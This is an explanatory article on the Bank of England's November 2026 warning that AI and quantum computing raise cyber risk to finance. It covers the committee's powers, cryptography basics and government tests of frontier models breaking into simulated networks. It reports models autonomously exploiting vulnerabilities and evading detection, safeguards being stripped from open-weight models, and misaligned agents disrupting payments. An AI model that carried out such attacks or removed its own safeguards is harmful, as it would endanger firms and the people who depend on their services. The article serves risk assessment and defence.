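# The Bank of England's November 2026 warning on AI, quantum computing and cyberattacks

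## Who issued the warning, and what does a reader need to know first?

The Bank of England is the central bank of the United Kingdom. It sets interest rates, supervises banks and insurers, and runs the service banks use to settle large payments with one another. On 26 November 2026 it published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the second of that year's two reports on the health of the financial system. In it, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) warned that artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing are raising the threat of cyberattacks on the financial system. The committee told firms to treat the move to quantum-resistant cryptography as a priority.

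### The committee and its purpose

The FPC looks for risks to the whole UK financial system and acts to reduce them. It exists because of the 2008 financial crisis, when the government had to bail out several banks. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page, policymakers concluded that supervising banks one at a time was not enough, because nobody was responsible for watching the whole system. An interim committee started work in 2011, and the law that made it permanent took effect in April 2013.

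Thirteen people normally sit on the FPC. Six are Bank executives: the Governor, Andrew Bailey, who chairs it, four Deputy Governors, and the Executive Director for financial stability strategy and risk. The chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a separate regulator, has a seat, and so does a Treasury official, who has no vote. The Chancellor of the Exchequer appoints the remaining five from outside the Bank. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Chancellor must be satisfied that these five have relevant knowledge or experience, but the Act does not require a background in computing or cryptography. *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) reports that the committee often draws on staff elsewhere in the Bank for specialist matters. The FPC's authority on cyber risk therefore lies mainly in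 judging what an attack would do to the financial system, and it depends largely on others to assess what attackers and their machines can do.

Parliament gave the FPC the main objective of helping the Bank protect and enhance the stability of the UK financial system. Subject to that, the committee must support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment. The Act bars it from pursuing safety in ways it thinks would significantly damage the financial sector's ability to contribute to growth, and requires it to weigh the burdens it imposes against the benefits. These constraints matter because the warning calls for firms to spend money now to protect against an attack that may be years away.

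The risks in question are systemic, meaning that trouble in one place could disrupt the whole financial system and harm the economy. The legal definition also covers risks to "a significant part of that system", and applies whether the trouble starts in Britain or abroad. The Act's examples are financial, such as connections between institutions and unsustainable growth in debt, and do not include cyberattacks. Bennett and colleagues point out that the examples are not exhaustive, and they count operational disruption, including from cyberattacks, as a further source of systemic risk. Such disruption can start a shock or worsen one already under way.

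What the FPC protects is clearer from HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), which the Chancellor sent to the Governor on 28 October 2026, a month before the warning. There the Treasury describes the purpose of stability as avoiding serious interruptions to the vital functions of finance: making and settling payments, channelling money from savers to borrowers, and insuring against risk. By this standard the size of a theft is a poor guide. A fraud that costs one large bank £50 million may matter only to that bank and its shareholders. An attack that steals nothing but stops payments across the country for several days could matter to everyone. (How long is too long is a question of impact tolerances, which the FPC and firms set for vital services.)

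The warning also fits the priorities the Bank of England lists for the FPC for 2026 to 2029, which include emerging risks from technological innovation and risks to operational resilience. In the October letter, the Chancellor thanked the FPC for its work on AI.

### What the committee can order and what it can only urge

The FPC can respond to a risk with a direction, a recommendation or a published judgement, and these differ greatly in force.

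A direction is an instruction to the FCA or to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises individual banks and insurers. The regulator must comply as soon as reasonably practicable. But the FPC can issue directions only for tools that the Treasury has prescribed by order, normally with Parliament's prior approval, and it cannot direct a regulator to act on a single named firm. Bennett and colleagues report that, as of September 2024, the list of prescribed tools covered certain bank capital requirements, limits on bank leverage and limits on mortgage lending. Nothing on that list would let the FPC direct the PRA to make banks replace their encryption.

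A recommendation can cover a much wider range of subjects. When the FPC makes one to the PRA or the FCA on a "comply or explain" basis, the regulator must act on it or explain why it hasn't. The FPC must also justify the recommendation, including an estimate of costs and benefits where reasonably practicable. It made 24 recommendations between 2013 and September 2024, on subjects that included cyber resilience. It can also make recommendations to the Treasury, other parts of the Bank or anyone else, though they have no statutory duty to respond.

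The committee can also simply state a judgement in a report. The Act requires the FPC to publish two financial stability reports a year, each assessing the risks to the system, and the Bank presents them to Parliament. No one has a legal duty to act on them. Even so, Parliament evidently expected publication to have some effect, because the Act tells the committee to consider what it can contribute by disclosing its views about possible systemic risks. Before the UK left the European Union, for example, the FPC kept a public checklist of arrangements that other bodies needed to put in place to avoid disruption. Most of the tasks fell to the government and firms, and the committee's part was to show what remained undone. Bennett and colleagues think a warning is sometimes enough to make the private sector act, but say experience before the 2008 crisis showed that it is not always enough.

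These forms can be hard to tell apart in practice. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the FPC "asked" the Bank and the FCA for further work on agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little human involvement. The heads of both bodies sit on the FPC, so a request like this easily reaches the people who must carry it out.

Telling firms to treat something as a priority does not by itself create a legal duty, so a bank that did nothing about quantum-resistant cryptography after 26 November would not break the law merely by ignoring the FPC. It would still have to satisfy its supervisors, who have their own rules on how firms manage technology risk, and for most firms the pressure to act will come from them.

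### Who does what when software fails

Four UK bodies come up repeatedly in discussions of the warning, and the example of a single software flaw can show how their work differs. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, for instance to get into a system without a password. The usual fix is a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. Suppose researchers find a vulnerability in a program that many British banks use to handle payments.

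The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cyber security, would assess the flaw, publish advice on it and help with serious attacks. It is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and does not regulate banks. The PRA would want to know whether each bank and insurer it supervises had found and patched the program on its systems, and whether the firm would remain safe and sound if an attack came first. The FCA, which oversees how firms treat customers and whether markets work fairly, would look at harm to customers and markets and deal with the many smaller firms the PRA does not supervise. The FPC would look at risks shared across firms. If every large bank ran the same program, one attack might stop payments everywhere, and no single firm's precautions could prevent that.

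Separately from the PRA, the Bank also supervises financial market infrastructure: the payment systems, clearing houses and settlement systems that firms share. The Treasury sets the FPC's remit and, with Parliament, decides its powers. The authorities sometimes issue joint statements, as the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury did on frontier AI in May 2026.

Their common concern is operational resilience, the ability to keep vital services running, or restore them quickly, when systems fail or are attacked. This differs from financial strength, since a bank with ample capital can still be unable to make a payment because its computers are down.

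Patching protects resilience but can also damage it, since any change to a live system may break something. In the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the FPC said it expected frontier AI to speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities. Firms would then have to patch more quickly and more often, with more risk of disruption if they managed the changes badly. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier AI in 2024 would not count in late 2026.

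### What cryptography does in one payment

The quantum half of the warning concerns the cryptography used in payments. In a house purchase, for example, the buyer's solicitor might have to send £400,000 to the seller's solicitor, who uses a different bank. She logs in to her bank's website, enters the account details and approves the payment. Her bank then sends a message to the Bank of England's settlement service, Real-Time Gross Settlement, which moves the money from her bank's account at the Bank of England to the account of the other solicitor's bank. The Bank of England describes this service as sitting at the heart of UK payments. The details differ from bank to bank, but the cryptography serves much the same purpose in all of them.

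When the solicitor's computer connects to her bank's server, the two machines need a secret number, or key, to scramble what they send. They do not share one yet, and strangers may be listening on the networks between them. Public-key cryptography solves this problem. Each machine picks a private key at random, calculates a matching public key from it, and sends the public key openly. Each then combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both arrive at the same secret number.

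Suppose both machines publicly agree to take powers of 5 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The solicitor's computer picks 7 as its private key and sends 17, the remainder for 5⁷. The server picks 3 and sends 10, the remainder for 5³. The computer then calculates 10⁷ and the server 17³, and both get a remainder of 14. The results match because each machine has in effect calculated 5 to the power of 21 (7 × 3). An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 17 and 10, but needs the 7 or the 3 to get to 14. With numbers this small, anyone could find them by trial and error. When the dividing number is hundreds of digits long and properly chosen, the two machines can still do the calculations in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer work back to a private key in any useful time. Many current systems replace the powers with points on a curve, which allows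 shorter keys, but the principle is the same.

This step fails if an attacker can work out the private key from the public key. The attacker then gets the shared secret and can read the whole conversation. They can do this even years later, using a recording of the traffic.

Next, both machines turn the shared secret into a key for a fast cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. The solicitor's login details, the account numbers and the amount travel encrypted, but an attacker who breaks the encryption can read them. The harm may be slight for one house purchase, but across a bank's whole traffic it would expose who pays whom, along with passwords that might also work elsewhere.

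The system uses digital signatures because encryption does not prove who is at the other end. A digital signature is cryptographic proof of who sent a message and that it was not altered. The sender's software condenses the message into a short fingerprint and uses the sender's private key to calculate a signature from it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. If someone changes one digit of the account number in transit, the check fails.

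The house purchase uses digital signatures at several points. The bank's server signs its side of the opening exchange so that the solicitor's computer can verify that it has reached the real bank. With many business accounts, a card or phone then signs her approval of the payment. Her bank signs the message it sends for settlement. An attacker who could forge the server's signature could pose as the bank and collect her login details. One who could forge her approval could empty the client account. Forging the bank's settlement message would be worse, because the settlement service might move money that no bank had agreed to send, and its settlements are final. Payment limits and manual checks would stop some of these attempts. Software suppliers also sign their patches, so a forger might trick a bank into installing malicious software disguised as a patch.

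An attacker can achieve many of the same goals without breaking the underlying mathematics. A vulnerability in a machine that stores a private key may let an intruder copy the key, or change the payment before anyone signs it. The AI half of the warning is mostly about such attacks, while the quantum half is about breaking the mathematics.

A quantum computer stores information in quantum bits, or qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. Its programs make these combinations interfere, so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and right ones remain. A quantum computer has little or no advantage for most tasks, but for a few, including working out a private key from its public key, it needs vastly fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer.

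## What did the November 2026 report say about cyber threats?

The FPC set out its warning in the *Financial Stability Report* and the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), both published on 26 November 2026. The Record describes the meeting a week earlier at which the committee agreed its views. Both documents open with the same summary, and the Record adds 18 paragraphs on the discussion of cyber and other operational risks. Two other Bank committees joined the FPC for that discussion, one that takes the PRA's most important decisions and one that oversees the supervision of financial market infrastructure. Their presence matters because most of the pressure on firms to act will come from supervisors.

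Much of the report concerned other risks. The FPC warned that companies are borrowing heavily to build AI data centres, which ties lenders, investors and technology firms more closely together. It expected bond sales by the largest cloud companies to exceed $305 billion in 2026, or about 8% of global bond issuance by companies with good credit ratings. It also backed lower requirements for bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Together with changes already announced, this would reduce the requirement for major UK banks by about half a percentage point of their risk-weighted assets. The committee also discussed AI agents that trade or move money on their own. If many agents reacted to the same news in the same way, they could speed up withdrawals from a bank or make markets more volatile, even if each agent did what its owner wanted. Unlike a cyberattack, this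 could happen without an attacker. The FPC thought that vital parts of the financial system still made little use of such agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), only 2% of firms in an October survey by the Bank and the FCA had deployed agents with broad autonomy.

### How certain and how binding were the statements?

The table paraphrases the report's main statements about cyber threats. Open-weight models (second row) are AI models that their developers publish for anyone to download and run.

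| Subject | What the FPC said | How certain | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Recent advances are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat | Stated as fact | Now | Judgement |
| AI | Open-weight models will help attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities faster and on a larger scale | Firm on direction, with no estimate of size | No date | Judgement |
| AI | Safe use of frontier AI should strengthen defence | Likely | No date | Judgement |
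| AI and quantum | Firms need to keep pace with cyber threats and be able to recover quickly | Firm | From now on | Request |
| Quantum | Quantum computing could compromise widely used cryptography | Possible | "Further ahead" | Judgement |
| Quantum | An orderly move to quantum-resistant cryptography is a priority | Firm | Decisions now, completion by 2035 | Judgement that implies a request |
| Quantum | Firms with the greatest systemic impact should move faster than the national timetable | Firm | Ahead of deadlines in 2028, 2031 and 2035 | Judgement that implies a request |

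These statements on cyber risk are judgements that the FPC left supervisors to turn into demands. None is a recommendation or a direction in the legal sense. An annex to the Record lists only two outstanding FPC recommendations, one on the remit of the Pensions Regulator and the other limiting mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income. The committee did use a formal power at the same meeting, when it kept one of the capital requirements for banks at 2%.

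In some of its judgements, the FPC writes that firms "will need to" keep pace with cyber threats and stresses the importance of engaging with guidance from regulators. Its main example of this guidance is a consultation paper on managing cyber risk, which the Bank, the PRA and the FCA had issued on 19 November. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the proposed guidance would clarify how existing rules apply to cyber risk without adding new ones.

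The FPC warns that a failure to act "will compromise firms' operational resilience" and could affect the whole financial system. It also acknowledges that the work puts a strain on firms, because defending against AI-assisted attacks, replacing cryptography and preparing to recover from disruption all need the same technology specialists and managers' time. The committee tells firms to manage these competing priorities effectively but does not rank them, so a bank with too few specialists must decide for itself which job should wait.

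### What did the FPC say about frontier AI?

The FPC treats the AI threat as already present. On its web page for the report, the Bank of England says that cyber and operational risks "have risen significantly". The committee attributes the change since July mainly to more capable open-weight models and more sophisticated AI agents.

The FPC noted that open-weight models can be cheaper to run than proprietary ones and that their safeguards are easier to disable or remove. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse to help with an attack, or close the account of a user who keeps asking. A developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a private copy, which nobody can recall, and retrain it to stop it refusing requests.

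The committee's wording grows firmer through the argument. In the Record's fuller account, open-weight models have "the potential" to make advanced AI more available and useful to malicious actors. The FPC then judged that this "would further increase" the speed and scale at which attackers can find and exploit vulnerabilities. The Record reports the meeting in the past tense, so "would" probably means "will", and the committee seems confident about the direction of change. It doesn't estimate how much faster attacks will become or how likely one is to seriously disrupt the UK financial system.

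The FPC is particularly concerned that firms share software and suppliers, so one flaw could disrupt many of them at once. It cites recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as evidence of this dependence, but does not attribute them to attackers. The outages show how far trouble at one supplier can spread, but they are not evidence that AI has made attacks more likely.

AI agents can cause harm from inside a firm, without an attacker. UK financial firms are adopting agents, and the FPC expects the risk of misalignment, in which an agent acts against the aims of its developers or users, to grow as agents take on more complex tasks with less human involvement. A misaligned agent with permission to change a payment system could interrupt payments. This is one reason the committee speaks of "cyber and operational risks" together. It says "recent incidents" have demonstrated the problem, but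 the Record does not identify them, so readers cannot judge from it how serious they were or whether any involved a financial firm.

The FPC also expects frontier AI to help defenders. Firms that deploy it safely should be able to find and fix vulnerabilities more quickly, and to spot ways of exploiting flaws that had looked minor. The committee does not predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more. It does not expect official action to eliminate the effects of disruption, but wants the financial system to be able to contain an incident, keep critical services going and recover.

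### What did the FPC say about quantum computing?

The FPC says that quantum computing "could" compromise widely used cryptography "further ahead", but doesn't give a year. It still calls the move to quantum-resistant cryptography a priority and says that it affects decisions firms have to take now. Quantum-resistant (or post-quantum) cryptography consists mainly of new public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and that their designers expect to withstand a quantum attack.

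Replacing a firm's cryptography will take years, so a firm that waited for proof that a quantum computer could break it would start too late. The committee points to the scale of the work and its long lead times. It also notes that data that seem secure now may not remain so, which is a problem for any record that must stay secret for a long time.

The Record's quantum passage gives dates only for the migration, not for when a quantum computer will be able to break today's cryptography. These dates come from the NCSC, whose roadmap encourages organisations to have a plan by the end of 2028, move their high-priority activities by the end of 2031 and finish by the end of 2035. The FPC judged it important for firms with the greatest systemic impact to be ahead of this timetable, but did not say by how much.

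In the Record, the FPC describes the threat to public-key cryptography as the "principal near-term threat", although its headline judgement puts the quantum danger further ahead. The Record does not explain the difference. The committee was most likely ranking targets, with public-key methods failing first and other kinds of cryptography later or not at all. It would be a mistake to read the phrase as a prediction that a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography will exist in the next few years.

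The main harm the FPC describes is a loss of trust. If an attacker broke public-key cryptography, people could lose confidence that contracts and transactions were authentic, or that old records were still accurate. The committee says this could affect financial stability, particularly if it hit systemically important firms, shared infrastructure or common suppliers.

In the same passage, the FPC says this cryptography might also fail if someone used frontier AI to exploit weaknesses in it. The headline judgement mentions only quantum computing. A weakness that AI discovers might emerge with less warning than a large quantum computer, which would probably take engineers years of visible progress to build.

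The FPC calls the transition "the immediate financial stability priority". Because the phrase comes in a discussion of quantum risk, it probably means that the transition is the first thing to do about that risk, not that it outranks every other risk in the report. The committee also wants the transition to be "orderly", because it is concerned that delays or mistakes could make disruption worse, given how closely firms depend on one another. For example, a bank that replaced its cryptography early might no longer be able to exchange messages with other banks.

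### What was new?

In December 2025 the FPC gave most prominence to dangers other than cyberattack. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025) opens by saying that risks to financial stability had increased during the year. Its opening list of key sources includes geopolitical tensions, the fragmentation of trade and financial markets, and pressure on government debt, but not cyberattack. The committee did raise operational resilience in the accompanying report. According to a summary by the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2025), geopolitical tensions and continued advances in technology had underlined how important resilience was to the services that households and businesses rely on. The summary does not single out any particular technology.

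By July 2026, according to MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026), the FPC was describing models that were increasingly able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, at greater scale and in multi-stage attacks. It told firms to act on the joint statement the authorities had issued in May. The banking industry body UK Finance (2026) took the message to be that cyber risk was not new, but that frontier AI could change its speed, scale and economics. It also noted that the Bank and the PRA planned to consult on how firms manage this risk. That consultation opened on 19 November.

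The AI half of the November warning partly repeated earlier ones. Paul Hannon of Dow Jones wrote in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) that the Bank had "repeated its warnings" about the threat frontier AI posed to financial firms' cyber security. The new part was the account of what had changed since July, which emphasized open-weight models and agents that are hard to control. The warning was also more prominent than in December, as one of the three paragraphs of the overall summary deals with frontier AI and its effect on cyber and operational risks.

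On quantum computing, the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe (财联社) reported in *英国央行拟下调银行资本要求 并警示AI热潮背后的债务风险* (2026) that the Bank had, for the first time in one of its half-yearly reports, asked financial firms to prioritise updating the core cryptography that protects their systems. The article does not compare the wording with earlier reports, so it gives no evidence that this was the first such request.

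The FPC's own account supports a narrower claim, that its message became more urgent in November. The November Record says the committee had "previously emphasised that firms should begin planning now". In November, the FPC called the transition to quantum-resistant cryptography a priority and spoke of "accelerating" long-term preparations. This may well be the first *Financial Stability Report* to use such strong language on the subject.

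### Do financial firms share the concern?

Financial firms were worried about cyberattacks well before November. Twice a year the Bank asks banks, insurers, investment funds and some large companies which five risks would most damage the UK financial system if they happened. In the Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026), covering the first half of the year, 82% of respondents named cyberattack, second only to geopolitical risk at 95%. Between 19 January and 16 February 2026, 57 firms responded, 66% of those the Bank approached.

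The table compares these results with those for the second half of 2025, from the Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2025). It uses the figures the Bank first published for each survey.

| Cyberattack in the survey | Second half of 2025 (59 firms) | First half of 2026 (57 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the five most damaging risks | 86% | 82% |
| The single most damaging risk | 20% | 26% |
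| Among the hardest risks for the firm to manage | 75% | 77% |
| Among the risks most likely to happen | 56% | 56% |

In 2025, 86% of respondents named cyberattack among their five risks, the highest share the survey had recorded. The Bank has since regrouped some of the older answers, which lowers that figure to 85%. With 57 respondents, each firm accounts for almost two percentage points, so the small fall in 2026 means little. The rise in the share calling cyberattack the most damaging risk, from 20% to 26%, equals about three firms. Since 2022, the share naming cyberattack among their five risks has moved between 70% and 86%, and it has not risen steadily alongside the rise of frontier AI.

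The survey is a useful measure of opinion but weak evidence about the threat. Respondents are generally executives in risk management or treasury, who may know little about how attackers work. The Bank also gives a small firm's answer the same weight as a large bank's. The fieldwork ended months before the July and November warnings, so the results cannot show how firms responded to either.

Concern about AI rose more sharply in the same survey. The share of respondents naming it among their five risks went from about 20% to 32%. However, their worries were notably about high share prices for AI companies and job losses, so the 32% does not measure how many feared AI-assisted attacks.

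Business Quarter reports that in a separate survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding financial firms expected the cyber security capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The article does not give the number of firms that responded or the number that expected the impact to be harmful overall.

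## How does frontier AI make attacks on financial firms easier?

To attack a bank, someone usually has to find a flaw in its systems, turn the flaw into a working attack or trick an employee into letting them in, and then move through the network to something worth stealing or stopping. Each step used to need skilled people, who are scarce and expensive. Frontier AI now supplies some of that skill cheaply, though the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others. (Whether AI can also break the cryptography that banks rely on is a separate question.)

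### What does AI change at each step?

The evidence is strongest that AI helps find vulnerabilities, and most of it comes from defenders. In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England described how the US developer Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By 22 May, Anthropic had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and reported 1,596 of them to the maintainers of 281 projects. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually publishes fewer than five vulnerabilities a month in its products. In May it published 26 and said that AI models scanning its code had found most of them.

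Attackers with a comparable model could search the same open-source code, which banks also use. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, and Anthropic had reported about 7% of them. Many of the rest may be real flaws that nobody had yet checked, but the total doesn't measure how many ways attackers could get into a bank.

Attackers also have to work out whether a flaw is useful, which used to take experts days. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, an account of how that company tests AI models on real systems, gives several reasons why a real flaw may be useless to an attacker. The faulty code may not run in a particular firm's setup, the attacker may be unable to send it any data, or the flaw may not combine with others to give access to anything valuable. According to The Star's *ECB hosts online meeting on AI cybersecurity challenge* (2026), Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank (ECB), which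 supervises the largest euro area banks, said that Mythos could turn minor vulnerabilities into serious attacks that had previously required teams of experts. The Bank of England cites a test in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates without its original code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert.

Attackers can also get in by deceiving staff. A language model can write a fluent message in the style of a colleague, adapt it to what the recipient has posted online and keep corresponding for weeks. Other AI tools imitate voices and faces. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about HK$200 million (roughly £20 million) after a video call on which the other participants, including an apparent finance chief, were fakes. At a bank, the help desk that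 resets passwords might be a more useful target. But a single case like Arup's doesn't show how often such deception works, and the main government tests of AI hacking leave this step out by starting with the model already inside the network.

Finally, AI lets attackers make more attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt to break into a bank has a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 87%. Few criminal groups have the staff to run 100 careful attacks at once, but anyone who can pay for the computing can run 100 copies of a model. The calculation overstates the attacker's chances against a single bank, because a defence that stops one attempt may stop them all, and repeated attempts are easier to notice. It is more accurate when the attempts are spread over many firms with different weaknesses. RAND's *Investigating the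 potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study of how much AI helps human attackers, recommends that companies' security teams prepare for attackers who persist for longer.

### Why do a few days matter so much to a bank?

When a software supplier releases a patch, attackers can compare the old version of the program with the new one and identify the flaw it fixes. Customers who have not yet installed the patch are then in more danger than before its release. Elderson said that Mythos could do this work, which used to take weeks, in hours or less.

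Banks can rarely install a patch on the day it arrives. According to the Bank of England, a firm has to confirm that the flaw is real, judge its severity, find every system and service it affects, and assign the work to the right team. The team then tests the change before putting it into live use. Old systems slow this process because newer programs may depend on them in ways that few current employees understand, and the original supplier may have stopped issuing patches. UK Finance warns that faster patching could cause outages and "change fatigue", and that firms have limited capacity for testing.

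The table uses illustrative numbers to show what happens when attackers get faster but a bank still patches at the same speed. The bank takes 14 days to test and install a patch. Attackers take either 30 days or 2 days to build a working attack after the flaw becomes public.

| Day | Attack takes 30 days | Attack takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Supplier announces the flaw and releases a patch | Supplier announces the flaw and releases a patch |
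| 2 | Bank is testing the patch | Attack is ready, and the bank is still testing |
| 14 | Bank installs the patch | Bank installs the patch |
| 30 | Attack is ready, but no longer works on this bank | |
| Result | 16 days to spare | 12 days exposed |

The bank acts the same way in both cases. If it halved its patching time to seven days, it would still be exposed for five. If it kept taking 14 days and faced ten such flaws a year, with no overlap between them, it would be exposed for 120 days.

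An exposed bank may still avoid a break-in by switching off the affected feature, restricting who can reach the system, or watching it closely until the patch is ready. However, the table assumes that attackers learn of the flaw only when the supplier announces it. If they find it first, the bank is exposed before day 0 and has no patch to install. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2026), which watches for risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, describes the change as a "collapse of defensive time buffers". The ECB no longer considers monthly patching adequate, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*.

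In December 2021, a critical flaw known as Log4Shell became public. It was in Log4j, free software that a great many programs use to record what they do. Attackers were using the flaw within a day. The government of Quebec shut down nearly 4,000 of its websites as a precaution while it checked which were at risk.

A bank on the 14-day schedule would still have been testing its patch when those attacks began. The attackers moved this quickly before current frontier models existed, but AI may make such speed common for flaws that used to take much longer to exploit. Some of the disruption came from organisations going offline to protect themselves, which a payment service could not do for long without causing the harm it was trying to avoid.

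### Which tests did the Bank rely on in July?

The Bank drew heavily in its July report on the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models. AISI tested models on short, separate hacking tasks and on simulated company networks.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the short tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5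 then did much better than either trend predicted.

By that point the tests had become too easy to measure the best models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same with the sixth after AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). AISI had set that limit low so that it could compare models over time, and says the results understate what the models can do. The human times are also rough, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. These problems make any exact doubling time doubtful, but they can't explain the improvement. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any one model.

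Tests on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, are closer to a real attack because the model has to plan and carry out a long series of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

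A 30% success rate is low for most software, but it may be enough for an attacker who can try again. The more serious limitation was that the networks were small and undefended, and the model started inside them. The Bank acknowledged in July that the results did not show that AI could reliably attack well-defended targets, but it told firms not to assume that this limitation would last.

### What did the December test add?

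AISI published a much stronger result on 1 December 2026, five days after the FPC's warning. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new range, the hardest AISI had built, which it developed as part of a series in consultation with the NCSC. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the model to find, so there was no guarantee that an attack could succeed.

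EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs for the two newest models. The table lists them alongside the earlier results.

| Range | Type of network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, undefended | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Small, undefended | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small, undefended | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
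| Zero Energy | Stronger controls, no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Stronger controls, no planted route | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | Stronger controls, no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI tested three models on Zero Energy, all from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while its two successors succeeded in every run that wasn't interrupted. The one interruption was in GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, which stopped because of a fault in the testing equipment unrelated to the model. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, money would hardly limit how many times an attacker could try.

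AI models got through AISI's test network without human help, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes that network as "hardened". This result removes two of the main reasons for discounting the July tests, that the networks were weak and that their designers had left a way through.

There are other reasons for caution. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same performance. But safeguards are easy to remove from open-weight models, which the Bank said in July were only four to eight months behind the best closed models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, got as far on The Last Ones as an Anthropic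 model released less than seven months earlier. If a similar gap held for harder networks, attackers might in 2027 have an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy, but progress on easier tests does not always carry over to harder ones.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found more mixed results for one of the same models. The model's average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. It scored 52% for evasion, or avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evasion matters a great deal for attacks on large banks, which employ people to watch their networks around the clock. An attacker that can break in reliably but is detected about half the time is still dangerous, but the bank has a chance to stop it.

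Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. This seems to contradict AISI's result, most likely because "hardened" covers a wide range of defences and the two organisations use different standards for it. Irregular builds its evaluations around real systems, while AISI designed a network for its test. Nobody has published a test of these models against a working bank with active defenders, so how well they would do against one is a matter of judgement.

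Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its internal "Critical" threshold, though it did not say that the model had. A model reaches this threshold if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

The NCSC treated the December result as a reason to act. Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. Firms therefore have good reason to revisit any plans they based on the July reservations.

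### What did the European Central Bank find?

AISI measures what models can do in a laboratory. On 16 November, the ECB published *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), in which Sándor Gardó, Benjamin Klaus, Guido Pistorius and Jonas Wendelborn examine what such models mean for banks. They conclude that AI could give attackers an advantage over defenders, at least in the near term.

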